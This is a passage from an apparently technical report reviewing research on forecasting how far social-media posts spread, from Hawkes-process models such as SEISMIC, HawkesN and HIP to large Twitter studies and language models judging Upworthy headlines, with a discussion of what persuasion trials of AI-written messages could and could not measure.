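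*E[T] = 1 + n·E[T], which gives E[T] = 1/(1 − n)*

The variance has two sources, because the smaller cascades vary in size and their number also varies:

*Var(T) = n·Var(T) + n·E[T]², which gives Var(T) = n/(1 − n)³*

| Branching factor | Mean total size | Standard deviation | Chance of no reshares at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 | 39% |

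At a branching factor of 0.9, the standard deviation of cascade size is three times the mean. More than half of cascades end with one reshare or none, while a few very large ones raise the average size to 10. The distribution has a heavy tail even though the calculation treats every post as equally good and every resharer as equally influential.

The forecast is also very sensitive to the branching factor when that factor is close to 1. If the true value is 0.95 and a forecaster estimates 0.90, an error of about 5%, the predicted mean size is 10 instead of 20. Estimating 0.50 when the true value is 0.55 lowers the prediction only from 2.2 to 2.

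The same formulas show how little a forecaster may gain from knowing a post's quality. Suppose half of all posts have a branching factor of 0.5 and the other half 0.9, and the forecaster knows which is which. The variance in cascade size within the two groups averages 452, while the difference between their means, 2 and 10, adds only 16. The best possible R² is therefore about 3%, and luck accounts for the rest of the variation, even though the better posts spread five times as far on average.

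Chance matters less for posts from large accounts, because many followers reshare them directly. If a post gets *m* direct reshares on average and each reshare then has a branching factor of *n*, the expected number of reshares is *m/(1 − n)* and the variance is *m/(1 − n)³*. With *m* = 1,000 and *n* = 0.9, the cascade averages 10,000 reshares with a standard deviation of only 1,000, because much of the random variation averages out over a thousand small cascades. The forecast is still sensitive to errors in *n*, however. If the true value is 0.95, the average is 20,000. Predictions for large accounts are therefore limited mainly by how well the inputs are measured, rather than by chance, as they are for small accounts.

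One part of this calculation, the mean size, closely matches data from real discussions. Meagher and Friel (2025), in *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards*, fitted Hawkes models to Reddit's forum about Ireland, with comments in place of reshares. Over six weeks in 2019, the forum had 38,616 discussions containing 117,787 posts and comments, an average of 3.05 per discussion. They estimated a branching factor of about 0.65, for which the formula gives a mean of 2.9.

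The Poisson assumption did less well. It implies that 52% of posts get no reply, but Meagher and Friel's fuller model, which lets some posts attract far more replies than others, gives 58% to 62%. In that model, the most engaging fifth of posts attracts about half of all direct replies. The spread of sizes is therefore wider than the Poisson formula implies. Some of the extra spread may be predictable, however, because a post can attract many replies by being interesting.

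### SEISMIC

Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015), in *SEISMIC*, turned the Hawkes process into a practical forecasting method for Twitter. Their model replaces the single branching factor with three separate ingredients:

*λ(t) = p(t) × Σ nᵢ φ(t − tᵢ)*

Here *nᵢ* is the number of followers of the person who made reshare *i*, with the original poster counted as *i* = 0. The kernel *φ* now describes only reaction time, the delay between a post arriving in someone's feed and that person resharing it, so its area is 1. The infectiousness *p(t)* is the chance that a follower who receives the post will reshare it. It can change over time, for instance as the news in the post goes stale.

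Zhao and colleagues made one estimate of reaction times for the whole network, using 15 tweets from accounts with so many followers that nearly all the retweets probably came from direct followers. Reactions came at a roughly constant rate for the first five minutes and then slowed according to a power law, a curve that falls steeply at first but has a long tail.

Infectiousness differs between posts, so the method estimates it while the post spreads. In its simplest form, the estimate is

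*p = reshares so far ÷ effective number of people exposed so far*

The effective number counts each follower in proportion to how much of their likely reaction time has passed. If an account with 10,000 followers has just reshared the post, those followers hardly count yet, because few have had time to respond. The full method gives more weight to recent reshares and ignores those in the first half of the post's life, so that an unstable early period doesn't distort the estimate.

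The forecast then follows from the same reasoning as the branching calculation. If *n\** is the average number of followers that a resharer has, each reshare directly causes *p × n\** more on average, so this product is the branching factor. The expected final count is

*final reshares = reshares so far + p × (followers reached − effective number exposed) ÷ (1 − p × n\*)*

Suppose a post has 40 reshares, and the poster and resharers have 100,000 followers between them, of whom the model counts 80,000 as already exposed. Infectiousness is 40 ÷ 80,000, or 0.05%, so the remaining 20,000 followers should produce ten more direct reshares. If the average resharer has 1,000 followers, the branching factor is 0.5, those ten reshares lead to another ten, and the forecast is 60 in total. If the average is 1,800, the branching factor is 0.9 and the forecast is 140. At 2,000 or more, the branching factor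 is at least 1 and the formula gives no finite forecast.

Zhao and colleagues adjusted the formula to account for posts ageing and for overlap among resharers' followers. The ageing adjustment multiplies the predicted growth by a factor they chose to minimise the median error on earlier tweets. This factor was 0.80 after ten minutes, 0.56 after an hour and 0.33 after six hours. The method's accuracy therefore depends partly on how similar tweets spread in the past, as well as on branching theory.

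### How accurate SEISMIC was

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a complete record of Twitter from October and November 2011, which contained more than 3.2 billion tweets and retweets. They followed each tweet for 14 days and compared its final retweet count with the forecast. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the final count.

| Time since posting | Half of tweets had an error below | Three quarters below | 95% below |
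|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 25% | 44% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 15% | 30% | 62% |

SEISMIC's median error was about 30% lower than that of competing methods. It was also good at spotting the biggest successes early. The researchers kept a running list of the 500 tweets it predicted would do best. Ten minutes after posting, the list included 78 of the 100 tweets that ended up most retweeted, and after an hour it included 82.

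These results apply only to tweets that were already successful. Zhao and colleagues included only tweets with at least 50 retweets, a level that very few tweets reach, and every method in the comparison made its first forecast after the fiftieth retweet. The median tweet in SEISMIC's training data finished with 110, so a typical tweet had already received almost half its retweets by the time of the first forecast. SEISMIC does not predict which tweets will reach 50.

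The formula also fails during explosive growth. When infectiousness is at or above the threshold of 1/*n\**, the branching factor is at least 1 and the expected final count is infinite. Real cascades always stop because the audience is finite and interest fades. Their final size depends on how soon infectiousness drops below the threshold, and the reshares so far contain little information about when that will happen.

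One example was a tweet about the death of the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi that mentioned Justin Bieber. Chevrolet retweeted it about half an hour after it appeared, which may have kept it spreading. It stayed above the threshold for its first 70 minutes and became one of the most retweeted tweets in the test. Only 1.8% of the sample was above the threshold after 15 minutes, and 1.3% after an hour, but these tweets still matter if they include some of those with the largest audiences.

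Forecasts just below the threshold are also sensitive to estimation error. Even if infectiousness stays constant and the forecaster knows exactly how many people have seen the post, an estimate from 50 reshares has a standard error of about 14%, because the number of reshares is partly chance. If the true branching factor is 0.9, estimates one standard error too low and too high are 0.77 and 1.03. With the low estimate, each expected direct reshare eventually grows to about four reshares instead of the correct ten, and with the high estimate there is no finite forecast.

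### From a single number to a range

SEISMIC produces one expected size. O'Brien, Aleta and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying uncertainty in a predictive model for popularity dynamics*, derived the probability distribution of sizes for a general Hawkes process, both from the start and after some events have happened. In one of their examples, a discussion with a branching factor of 0.8 grows to five posts on average. They considered the average insufficient as a forecast by itself because the 95% prediction intervals were so wide.

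Their equations also explain why the timing of early activity is so informative. They compared two invented discussions, each with ten posts after ten hours and a branching factor of 0.8. In one, the posts arrived at equal intervals, and the formula predicts that they will eventually lead to about ten more. In the other, several posts arrived in the final hour, and the formula predicts about 17 more because the newer posts have not yet had time to attract replies. A forecast based only on the number of posts would miss this difference.

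O'Brien and colleagues checked their equations against a million simulated runs for each example, and the results agreed closely. The simulations used the same Hawkes model, so the test confirms the mathematics but not the model's fit to real posts. The researchers note that the forecasts can be only as accurate as the estimated parameters. An interval calculated for a branching factor of 0.90 does not allow for a true value of 0.95, so it is too narrow whenever the parameters are uncertain.

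### A finite audience and two likely outcomes

The basic Hawkes process assumes an unlimited supply of people, which is why its forecasts can be infinite. Rizoiu, Mishra and their co-authors corrected this with a version called HawkesN, in which the population has a fixed size *N*:

*λ(t) = (1 − Nₜ/N) × [μ + Σ φ(t − tⱼ)]*

*Nₜ* is the number of events so far. If half the population has already shared the post, the rate is half what it would otherwise be, and when everyone has shared it, the rate is zero.

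The researchers proved that HawkesN is closely related to the SIR model of epidemics, which divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. A reshare corresponds to an infection, and the fading of its influence corresponds to recovery. When the kernel is exponential and there is no background rate, the reshare rate in HawkesN equals the expected rate of new infections in the SIR model. Methods from epidemiology can therefore give the probability of each possible final size.

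Rizoiu and colleagues did this for a real cascade of tweets about a news article, with the population set at 80. Before the first reshare, the distribution had two peaks, one close to zero and a smaller one at about 65, meaning the cascade would probably either die almost immediately or spread through most of the population. After 27 events only the peak at large sizes remained, and after 47 it was narrower.

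The distribution for the starting point used other parameters estimated from the cascade's own first 27 or 47 events, which no one could have known at that time. It still had two peaks, so in this model even a forecaster who knew the parameters before posting could not have told which outcome would follow.

Suppose a post has an initial branching factor of 1.5 in a population of 10,000. It has a 42% chance of dying out early and a 58% chance of taking off and reaching about 5,800 people. The average reach is about 3,400, but almost no such post would end up near that size. Forecasting the average minimises the squared error, but it would be more useful to state the probability of each outcome.

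HawkesN is more useful for explaining early uncertainty than for reducing it, because the population size is hard to estimate. Rizoiu and colleagues simulated 100 cascades in a population of 100 and tried to estimate the population size from the timing of the events. Using the first 5% of each cascade, their method had no valid solution in 56 cases, and it needed about half the events to give accurate estimates. On real Twitter data, HawkesN described the later part of a typical cascade better than the ordinary Hawkes model did, but its performance varied greatly when it was fitted to less than 40% of the events.

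Meagher and Friel's forecasts for Reddit similarly improved once a discussion was under way. They scored each model against a baseline that used the distribution of past discussion sizes, so that 0 meant no improvement on the baseline and 1 meant a perfect forecast. At the moment of posting, none of their five Hawkes models beat the baseline. After two to four hours of comments, all of them scored above 0.5. The simplest model forecast size as well as the richest one, even though the richest accounted for the forum's daily rhythm and the differences between posts, and fitted the timing and structure of discussions far better.

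### Promotion from outside

SEISMIC has no background rate, so it treats every reshare as a response to the original post or an earlier reshare. Many videos and posts also gain attention from links on other sites, press coverage or paid promotion. Rizoiu, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Expecting to be HIP*, built a model of YouTube views that separates this outside attention from the response it sets off. In their Hawkes Intensity Process, or HIP, the expected number of views per day is

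*views = sensitivity × outside promotion + further views caused by earlier views*

Outside promotion was measured by how often people shared a video from YouTube or tweeted a link to it. A video's sensitivity is the number of views that one share or tweet brings directly. Its internal response is the total number of views that eventually result from each of those views, including the view itself. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of views per share or tweet.

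Four of the researchers' examples, measured 120 days after upload, show why both quantities matter:

| Video | Shares | Views | Compared with the gaming video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short gaming video | 351 | 634,370 | – |
| Collection of "ice bucket challenge" clips | 109 | 137,481 | Similar sensitivity and internal response |
| Comic lesson on infinity | 356 | 193,052 | Lower sensitivity |
| Video by a Portuguese creator | 311 | 93,959 | Lower internal response |

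The gaming video and the ice bucket collection had similar potential, and the researchers attribute the difference in their views to promotion. The gaming video had 3.22 times as many shares and 4.61 times as many views. In HIP, views rise in proportion to promotion, so shares explain only part of the difference. Unobserved promotion or small differences between the videos may explain the rest. The lesson on infinity had about as many shares as the gaming video but less than a third of its views, so promotion does not make up for low appeal. For about 4% of the videos in the full dataset, a thousand shares would be expected to bring less than one view.

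Rizoiu and colleagues tested HIP on 13,738 frequently shared and tweeted YouTube videos. They fitted the model to the first 90 days of each video's history and forecast the next 30. They measured error as the gap between a video's forecast and actual positions in a popularity ranking from 0 to 100. HIP's average error was 4.96 points, against 6.94 for a regression. For videos that received an unusual burst of promotion during the forecast period, HIP's average error was 5.11 points and the regression's was 9.24.

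Both methods used the actual number of shares during those 30 days, which a real forecaster would not have. The researchers therefore distinguish forecasting, where future promotion is known or planned, from prediction, where it is not. For example, one video about a brain disorder had 36 shares and 15,687 views in its first 90 days, then 229 shares and 2.42 million views in the next 30. It was already highly responsive according to HIP, but no one could have calculated its later views without knowing about the extra shares in advance.

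In a Hawkes model, the background rate also includes activity from paid promotion and networks of fake accounts. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026), a survey of research on AI-generated content, describes simultaneous spikes in that rate among unconnected groups of users as a strong sign of coordinated inauthentic activity. Major news can also reach many unconnected groups at once, so investigators would need other evidence to distinguish it from coordination. Both make reach hard to forecast, because forecasters cannot tell from past reshares when the next outside push will happen.

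### Newer models and their gains

Researchers now mostly forecast cascades with neural networks. *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Hawkes models as easy to interpret but limited in accuracy. The paper's system combines a post's early spread with its text, its images and information about the accounts involved. It also uses a language model to assess the post's potential from its author's influence, its content, its timing and the quality of its first resharers. The system had lower errors than earlier models on two datasets, but it needs data from the start of a cascade and forecasts only the later growth.

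SEISMIC needs the time of every reshare, but platforms often supply only running totals at irregular intervals. In *Before It's Too Late*, Tian, Booth and colleagues (2025) presented IC-Mamba, a model that works from such totals. It forecasts likes, shares, comments and emoji reactions on Facebook, with useful results 15 to 30 minutes after posting, and improved on the previous best method by 4.72%. Tian and colleagues also added up forecasts for all posts that expressed the same opinion, and used three to ten days of data to forecast total engagement up to 28 days ahead.

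Some published gains may be larger than a real forecaster would see. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Leakage to Fidelity*, note that most studies divide cascades at random into a training set and a test set. A model can then learn from cascades that happened after the ones it has to forecast, and these may involve the same users and bursts of activity. The researchers retested seven models using training data that came strictly before the test data. On a dataset of citations between physics papers, errors rose by between 38% and 151%, and the model that had ranked first with random division no longer did. The time-ordered test also changed which part of each cascade the models had to forecast, so the loss of information from later cascades may not explain the entire increase.

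On Twitter data, the best model in the time-ordered test had an error only 2% lower than the runner-up's. Its mean squared error was 1.17 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to missing the number of further reshares by a factor of two to three. This is not comparable with SEISMIC's median error of 15%, which is a percentage of the final total, most of which may already have happened, and covers only tweets with at least 50 retweets. Peng and colleagues did not include SEISMIC or HawkesN in their comparison, so it does not show how much the newer models improve on them.

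The set of users in the data also changes quickly. Of the users who took part in Twitter cascades in either of two consecutive two-day periods, only about 16% took part in both. A forecaster who estimates follower counts from last week's resharers is therefore using a largely different set of people from those resharing this week.

### What a laboratory test could supply

Hawkes models make it possible to state which inputs a forecast needs and which of them a persuasion trial could measure before a post exists:

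| Input | Could a laboratory measure it? |
|---|---|
| Infectiousness | Partly, by asking participants whether they would share the message |
| Followers of the people who reshare | No, this depends on who happens to see the post and pass it on |
| Reaction times | No, but past activity on the platform can supply them |
| Outside promotion | No, it depends on sponsors, journalists and other sites |
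| Size of the available audience | No, and it is hard to estimate even while a post is spreading |

Zhao and colleagues suggested that knowledge of a post's content could provide a starting estimate of its infectiousness, which the method then updates as reshares arrive. Laboratory results could supply this estimate, and would be most useful when there are few reshares to learn from. An estimate from five reshares has a standard error of about 45%, compared with 14% for 50, so the laboratory results would soon matter less than the observed spread.

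However, a trial alone could not measure infectiousness precisely enough. If the average resharer has 500 followers, the threshold for explosive growth is a resharing rate of one in 500, or 0.2%. Telling a branching factor of 0.90 from one of 0.95 would then mean telling a resharing rate of 0.18% from one of 0.19%, which by the usual statistical standards would take about 2.9 million participants for each message. People asked whether they would share something may also say yes far more often than one time in 500, so their answers cannot be used as the real rate.

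Trials might be better at comparing messages, but to translate a comparison into reach, researchers also need to know how such messages usually spread on the platform. Suppose participants are 20% more willing to share an AI-written message than a human-written one, and the same ratio holds on the platform. If the human-written message has a branching factor of 0.75, the AI-written one has 0.9, and the average total size rises from 4 to 10. If the human-written message has a branching factor of 0.1, the same advantage raises the average only from 1.11 to 1.14.

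A trial also cannot show who will pass the message on. At an infectiousness of 0.1%, a reshare by an account with a million followers directly causes 1,000 more reshares on average, while a reshare by an account with 200 followers causes 0.2. Participants' intentions to share do not indicate whether the post will ever reach an account as large as the first.

The ranking algorithm affects infectiousness. SEISMIC counts reshares per follower, including followers who were never shown the post, while a trial measures sharing among people who have seen it. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing what fraction of followers see the post, and a platform can change that fraction at any time. If it starts showing posts to half as many of each account's followers, a branching factor of 0.9 drops to 0.45 and the average cascade shrinks from 10 posts to 1.8, even though the message and people's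 willingness to share it haven't changed.

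## Predicting reach before a post goes out

A forecaster can look up some of the information that persuasion trials leave out before a post goes out, such as the account's follower count and how widely its earlier posts spread. In studies of very large Twitter datasets, this information predicted the average success of large groups of accounts very well but left most of the variation between individual posts unexplained.

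### Good averages, poor individual forecasts

*Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) followed 74 million posts of links by 1.6 million Twitter users in the autumn of 2009. It counted a post as a repost if the user followed someone who had already posted the same link. Most links were never reposted. Counting the original post, the average cascade had 1.14 posts and the median had one.

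The researchers used each account's first month to forecast its second. Their regression tree sorted accounts into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an account had more than a certain number of followers, and made the same forecast for every account in a group. The tree could use an account's age, activity, followers and past success, among other things, but it used only the number of followers and the average number of reposts by direct followers in the first month. Accounts in the top group had at least about 1,870 followers and averaged at least 6.2 such reposts, and their forecast was about 8.7 reposts per link.

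The forecasts had an R² of 0.98 when compared with the average result in each group, but only 0.34 when compared with the results of individual accounts. To see how both can be true, suppose that 5% of posts from large accounts and 1% of posts from small accounts get 100 reposts, and all other posts get none. A forecaster who predicts 5 reposts for each post from a large account and 1 for each post from a small account will match both group averages almost exactly, given enough posts. But every individual prediction will be wrong, because each post gets either 100 reposts or none. If half the posts come from each group, the R² for single posts is only about 0.01.

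Large cascades were similarly rare on Twitter. They mostly came from accounts with many followers whose past posts had spread well, but most such accounts did not produce them.

The 0.34 describes each account's average over all the links it posted, on a logarithmic scale, although Martin and colleagues quote it as a result for individual cascades. Averaging removes some of the luck. Bakshy and colleagues also made forecasts for single links, with an R² of 0.31. For these, they drew 1,000 links in equal numbers from ten bands of cascade size, so that the sample would include large cascades, and paid people on Mechanical Turk to rate them. They had 795 links left after removing spam, broken links and pages in other languages.

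The raters reported how interesting they found each page, how positive it made them feel, and whether they would share it. A laboratory could collect the same information about an AI-written message. Links rated more interesting or more positive spread further on average, but none of the ratings, including willingness to share, improved a forecast that already included the account's followers and past success. Bakshy and colleagues suggest that content seems decisive because people explain successes after the fact and overlook the far more numerous failures with the same attributes. With only 795 links, the researchers could also have missed a modest contribution from content.

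The researchers advised marketers to pay many accounts and rely on their average result. They assumed each account charged one cent per follower for a sponsored tweet. If finding and recruiting an account cost nothing, the least influential accounts brought over fifteen times as many reposts per dollar as the most influential. The most influential accounts brought the most reposts per dollar only when recruiting each account cost about $1,000. These figures come from links that users had chosen to post, and the researchers warn that material supplied by a marketer may spread differently.

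### 852 million tweets

Martin and colleagues had more data and many more features. They collected tweets from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular English-language sites, removed likely spam, and counted retweets until the end of March. This left 852 million tweets by 51 million users. They trained their models on the first three weeks of February and tested them on the last week, so the test data came after the training data, as in real forecasting.

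The researchers described a tweet's content by the site it linked to, the time of posting, a spam score, a subject category and a topic inferred from the page title. They inferred an account's usual topics from the names of the Twitter lists other users had placed it on. They measured past success by the average number of retweets for the last 200 tweets containing the same link and the average for the account's own last 200 tweets.

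| What the forecaster knew | R² |
|---|---|
| Content and topic of the tweet | close to 0 |
| Content, plus the past success of the same link | below 0.05 |
| Account's followers, accounts followed, number of tweets and age | almost 0.2 |
| Account features, plus the account's past success | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| Everything together | hardly any higher |

The lower figure in the fourth row is for all the tweets, and the higher one is for the 183 million tweets that had data for every feature. That subset contained 72% of all retweets. The account's past success alone predicted reach almost as well as all the features combined.

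A link's past success explained less than a twentieth of the variance in reach when the forecaster did not know who was posting, even though it records how real users responded to exactly the same page. A laboratory score is at best an indirect estimate of that response. The data on past success had gaps, since links that nobody had tweeted before had no record.

Martin and colleagues argue that much of the remaining variance is probably chance, because adding features stopped improving the model's predictions. But their content features were crude. A joke and a dry summary that linked to the same article would have had almost the same content features, so a system able to read the tweets might have done better.

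### Eight billion simulated cascades

Martin and colleagues used a simulation to find out how well a forecaster could do with perfect information. They built a network of 7 million accounts in which, as on Twitter, a few accounts had far more connections than the rest. A post started at one account. In each round, every account that had just received the post passed it to each of its neighbours with a fixed probability, and the cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers.

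The researchers described a post's quality by its reproduction number, which corresponds to the branching factor in a Hawkes model. They combined 10,000 starting accounts with 800 levels of quality and simulated each combination 1,000 times, for 8 billion cascades. Runs of the same combination differ only by luck, because the account and the post are the same. The researchers then weighted the combinations to resemble Twitter and calculated the highest R² any forecaster could reach.

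When all posts had the same quality, that limit was 0.93 for reproduction numbers of 0.2 to 0.3, which gave about the same average cascade size as the real data. The starting accounts differed so much in their connections that knowing which account posted was nearly enough to predict a post's reach.

The limit fell to 0.60 when quality averaged 0.2 and varied by 15% between posts, even though the forecaster still knew each post's exact quality. Martin and colleagues think this is probably because more of the posts are highly infectious, and the cascades from such posts vary most in size from run to run, as they do in a Hawkes model.

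They then gave the forecaster only a noisy estimate of quality. At an average quality of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error rose from 20% to 30%. They describe the posts in this test as identical, but a forecaster who knew that could ignore the estimates without losing accuracy. The result is easier to interpret as the accuracy lost when a forecaster has no other information about a post's quality.

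These limits come from a simplified model. It has no ranking algorithm, its network never changes, and a post is equally likely to appeal to every user. We therefore cannot use the limits to work out how much of the unexplained variance on the real Twitter was luck.

### What a noisy laboratory score could add

Suppose a laboratory tried to estimate a message's sharing rate to within 20% to 30%, as in the simulation. If one reader in 1,000 shares the message, a relative standard error of 20% requires about 25 shares, and so about 25,000 participants for that one message. A relative standard error of 30% requires about 11,000 participants. Both figures account only for sampling error.

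Even an accurate score would do little for a single forecast if content accounts for a small part of the variance. Say that a message's appeal accounts for 5% of the variance in reach, and that the laboratory score has a correlation of 0.5 with appeal. If the relationships are linear, the score accounts for

*0.5² × 5% = 1.25%*

of the variance. A developer who used it to forecast the reach of one post would do hardly better than by always predicting the average.

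A developer comparing two AI models has an easier task, because random errors shrink when averaged over many messages. With 400 messages per model and a random error of 30% in each score, the error in a model's average is 1.5%. But testing more messages does not remove a consistent bias. If participants say they would share one model's careful, balanced posts but actually share the other model's angry ones, the comparison will rank the wrong model higher.

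### Why some studies report high accuracy

Other researchers have described the spread of posts as highly predictable, often because they set an easier task. Martin and colleagues listed several examples in a talk on their Twitter study. In 2013, Jenders and co-authors predicted whether a tweet would pass a certain number of retweets, and reported an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that are real with the share of real successes that the model predicted, and a perfect score is 1. Martin and colleagues point out that a naive baseline also did extremely well on this task. In 2010, Hong and Davison predicted whether people would retweet an item at all, and their F1 was 0.47.

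Many studies also use balanced samples, with as many successful posts as unsuccessful ones, which can make a model look more reliable than it would be on a real platform. Suppose a model correctly flags 80% of the posts that will succeed and wrongly flags 20% of those that won't. In a balanced sample, 80% of its flags are right. If only 3% of posts succeed, as with tweets that reach ten retweets, the same model flags 24 successes and 194 failures out of 1,000 posts, so only 11% of its flags are right.

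Observing a post's early spread improves predictions the most. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, studied 150,572 photos posted publicly on Facebook in June 2013, each with at least five reshares. They predicted whether a photo, once it had five reshares, would reach ten, the median final number for these photos. Half the photos reach the median by definition, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

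Reaching the median is the same as doubling in size because of how the cascade sizes are distributed. They roughly follow a power law, in which the share of cascades with at least *k* reshares that go on to reach *x* is

*(k/x)^(α − 1)*

The exponent α was about 2, so the share is about *k/x*, which is one half when *x = 2k*. Cheng and colleagues could therefore set the same kind of task for cascades of any size, with a 50% baseline.

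| Information used after five reshares | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Content of the photo and caption | 55.8% |
| Original poster | 63.7% |
| Structure of the network and early reshares | 67.1% |
| Timing of reshares and views | 78.0% |
| All features | 79.5% |

Only the content row comes close to a forecast made before posting, and it is barely better than guessing. Even the features of the original poster included the number of people who had seen the photo by the fifth reshare, which is known only after posting. The researchers tested the models by repeatedly dividing the photos into training and test sets, rather than by forecasting a later period.

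Predictions were slightly more accurate for larger cascades, so it was easier to tell whether 25 reshares would become 50 than whether five would become ten. Accuracy was above 80% for photos posted by pages, such as those of brands and celebrities, and just under 70% for photos posted by ordinary users. Even a correct prediction that reshares will double leaves a wide range of outcomes, since a photo that passes ten reshares could stop at eleven or reach 10,000.

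Cheng and colleagues also studied cases in which different people independently uploaded the same photo, similar to the Music Lab's parallel worlds. Cascades of the same photo differed greatly in size, but after seeing a small initial part of each, the researchers could predict well which would become the largest.

### Recent forecasts from the post alone

Content models have improved greatly since 2016 and can now interpret text and images that earlier models reduced to topic labels and colour patterns. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested such models in *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, using discussions from the social network Bluesky and three Reddit forums. Their best model combined text, images where available, posting time, the pattern of replies and, for Bluesky only, the author's follower count.

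The table gives its R² for predicting the final number of posts in a discussion and the likes or net upvotes on the original post. In each cell, the first value is for the forecast from the original post alone, and the second is for the forecast after the longest observation period.

| Source | Observation period | Posts in the discussion | Likes or net upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 20 minutes | 0.21, then 0.55 | 0.50, then 0.62 |
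| Reddit, r/AMA | 60 minutes | 0.12, then 0.62 | 0.09, then 0.28 |
| Reddit, r/Gaming | 90 minutes | 0.13, then 0.69 | 0.18, then 0.39 |
| Reddit, r/Futurology | 180 minutes | 0.14, then 0.75 | 0.26, then 0.56 |

Forecasts improved in every case when they were made after posting rather than before, and forecasts of a discussion's size from the post alone were always poor. Likes on Bluesky were the most predictable outcome before posting. This fits the earlier evidence that follower counts matter, but the platforms differ in too many other ways to be sure that follower counts are the reason.

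Sahu and colleagues calculated R² from logarithms and selected the Bluesky data to include more large discussions than a random sample would. They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, but don't say whether the test discussions came later than the training ones. If they split the data randomly, forecasts of future discussions might be less accurate than the test results.

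The researchers also tested language models on the Bluesky data, using plain instructions, examples of similar posts, and additional training. All these approaches did worse than the specialised model on every outcome, with or without early replies, and plain instructions did worst.

### Language models as judges of headlines

Language models do much better when they only have to compare two versions of the same item. Most of the evidence comes from headline tests that Upworthy, a news site, ran between 2013 and 2015. In each test, the site randomly showed visitors one of several headlines for the same article and recorded how many clicked. A public archive holds 32,487 of these tests, according to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026).

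*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) compares models that were simply asked which headline would win with models trained on the clicks. Jung and An trained on headline tests from before October 2014, evaluated on later ones, and fixed the main comparisons before running them. Hofman and colleagues had recommended such precautions because researchers who try many models on the same test data can greatly overestimate the models' accuracy.

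| Forecaster | Picks the better of two headlines | Picks the best headline in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | roughly 25% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, asked | 53.7% | – |
| Simple classifier using word frequencies | 69.4% | 33.7% |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on each headline's share of clicks | 86.5% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on numbers of clicks | 87.4% | 47.0% |

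Training on clicks improved the same small model from near guessing to well above Opus 5.5. A simple classifier based on the meaning of sentences scored about 75%, also above Opus 5.5. Before it was trained on clicks, the small model favoured headlines phrased as questions, although that phrasing lowered clicks. People may say they dislike clickbait and still click on it, so a model trained on what people write may predict what they say they like rather than what they do.

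The figures for pairs make the task look easier than it is, because Jung and An used only the most clearly separated pair from each test. A third of the tests had no pair with a statistically significant difference. When the trained models had to choose among all the headlines in a test, usually about four, they were wrong more than half the time. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, because chance helps decide which headline gets the most clicks when they are almost equally appealing.

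In *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, Maiorano (2026) asked two models to score headlines from 190 Upworthy tests with clear winners as a generic reader would. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the winner 54.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 61.7%. When the models played ten different readers, accuracy fell to 39.1% and 42.0%, respectively. Neither model was trained on the clicks, so the study had no earlier training period to separate from the test. Maiorano examined the outcomes before choosing the tests and calls the study exploratory.

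On social media posts, a model trained for the prediction task also did better than one that was only prompted. Jung and An describe an earlier benchmark, PersuasionBench, in which models predicted which of two tweets by the same brand got more likes. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was right 60% to 62% of the time when given ten examples, while a smaller model trained on like counts was right 76% to 81%.

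These tests hold constant most of what makes reach hard to predict. Upworthy decided how many people saw each headline, so a winning headline had more clicks per view, not more views. Comparing two tweets by the same brand removes most of the difference between accounts. A model that is right about headlines 86.5% of the time can therefore help a publisher choose between drafts, but it can't predict whether the chosen one will reach a thousand people or a million.

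### Have better models raised the ceiling?

Even with perfect knowledge of the post and the account, the way posts spread limits how accurately reach can be forecast. A better content model cannot raise that limit, but it can bring forecasts closer to it by estimating a post's appeal with less error. In simulations by Martin and colleagues, reducing the error from 30% to 20% made a large difference, so the improvement in judging headlines could also matter for forecasts of reach.

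There is little evidence so far that modern language models make a post's reach easier to predict from its content. Forecasts for discussions on Bluesky and Reddit have an R² of 0.12 to 0.21, compared with less than 0.05 for content on Twitter in 2015. But the newer forecasts predict replies instead of retweets and use logarithms, and on Bluesky they also include follower counts. They also leave out the account's past success, the most useful feature in the Twitter study. A fair test would repeat that study's forecasts with a modern language model reading each tweet, and measure how much this raises R² above a forecast based on the account's record alone.

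Such a test might find only a small gain even if the language model judged appeal very well, because an account's record already reflects how good its posts usually are, as well as the size of its audience. Content adds information only to the extent that a post is better or worse than usual for that account. The gain could be larger for a new account with no record, whose reach is also harder to forecast.

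### Feeds that rely less on followers

On the Twitter of 2009 and 2015, posts spread mainly through followers, which helps explain why follower counts and past success dominated the forecasts. Feeds such as TikTok's choose many videos by predicting what each user will want to watch, whether or not the user follows the creator. Follower counts would be less useful for forecasting there, and either content or luck could matter more. The songs in the Music Lab had no followers, and their success still varied widely between worlds.

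*Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) gives some indirect support for the idea that reading the content reduces the advantage of popular items. It reports online experiments with two recommendation systems for short videos. The conventional system concentrated attention on a few popular videos, while one using an AI model that interprets images and text spread attention significantly more evenly. With the second system, users also watched 50% more videos at least halfway through. A more even spread leaves less room for an early lead to grow, but the experiments did not measure whether anyone could predict which videos would succeed.

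Other work on short videos predicts how viewers respond once they see a video. *Engagement Prediction of Short Videos with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) describes SnapUGC, a collection of 90,000 Snapchat videos. For each video, it records how much of it people watched and how many kept watching, averaged over more than 2,000 viewers. Models that combine images, sound and text predict these outcomes better than older methods based on video quality, and can do so before a video has any views.

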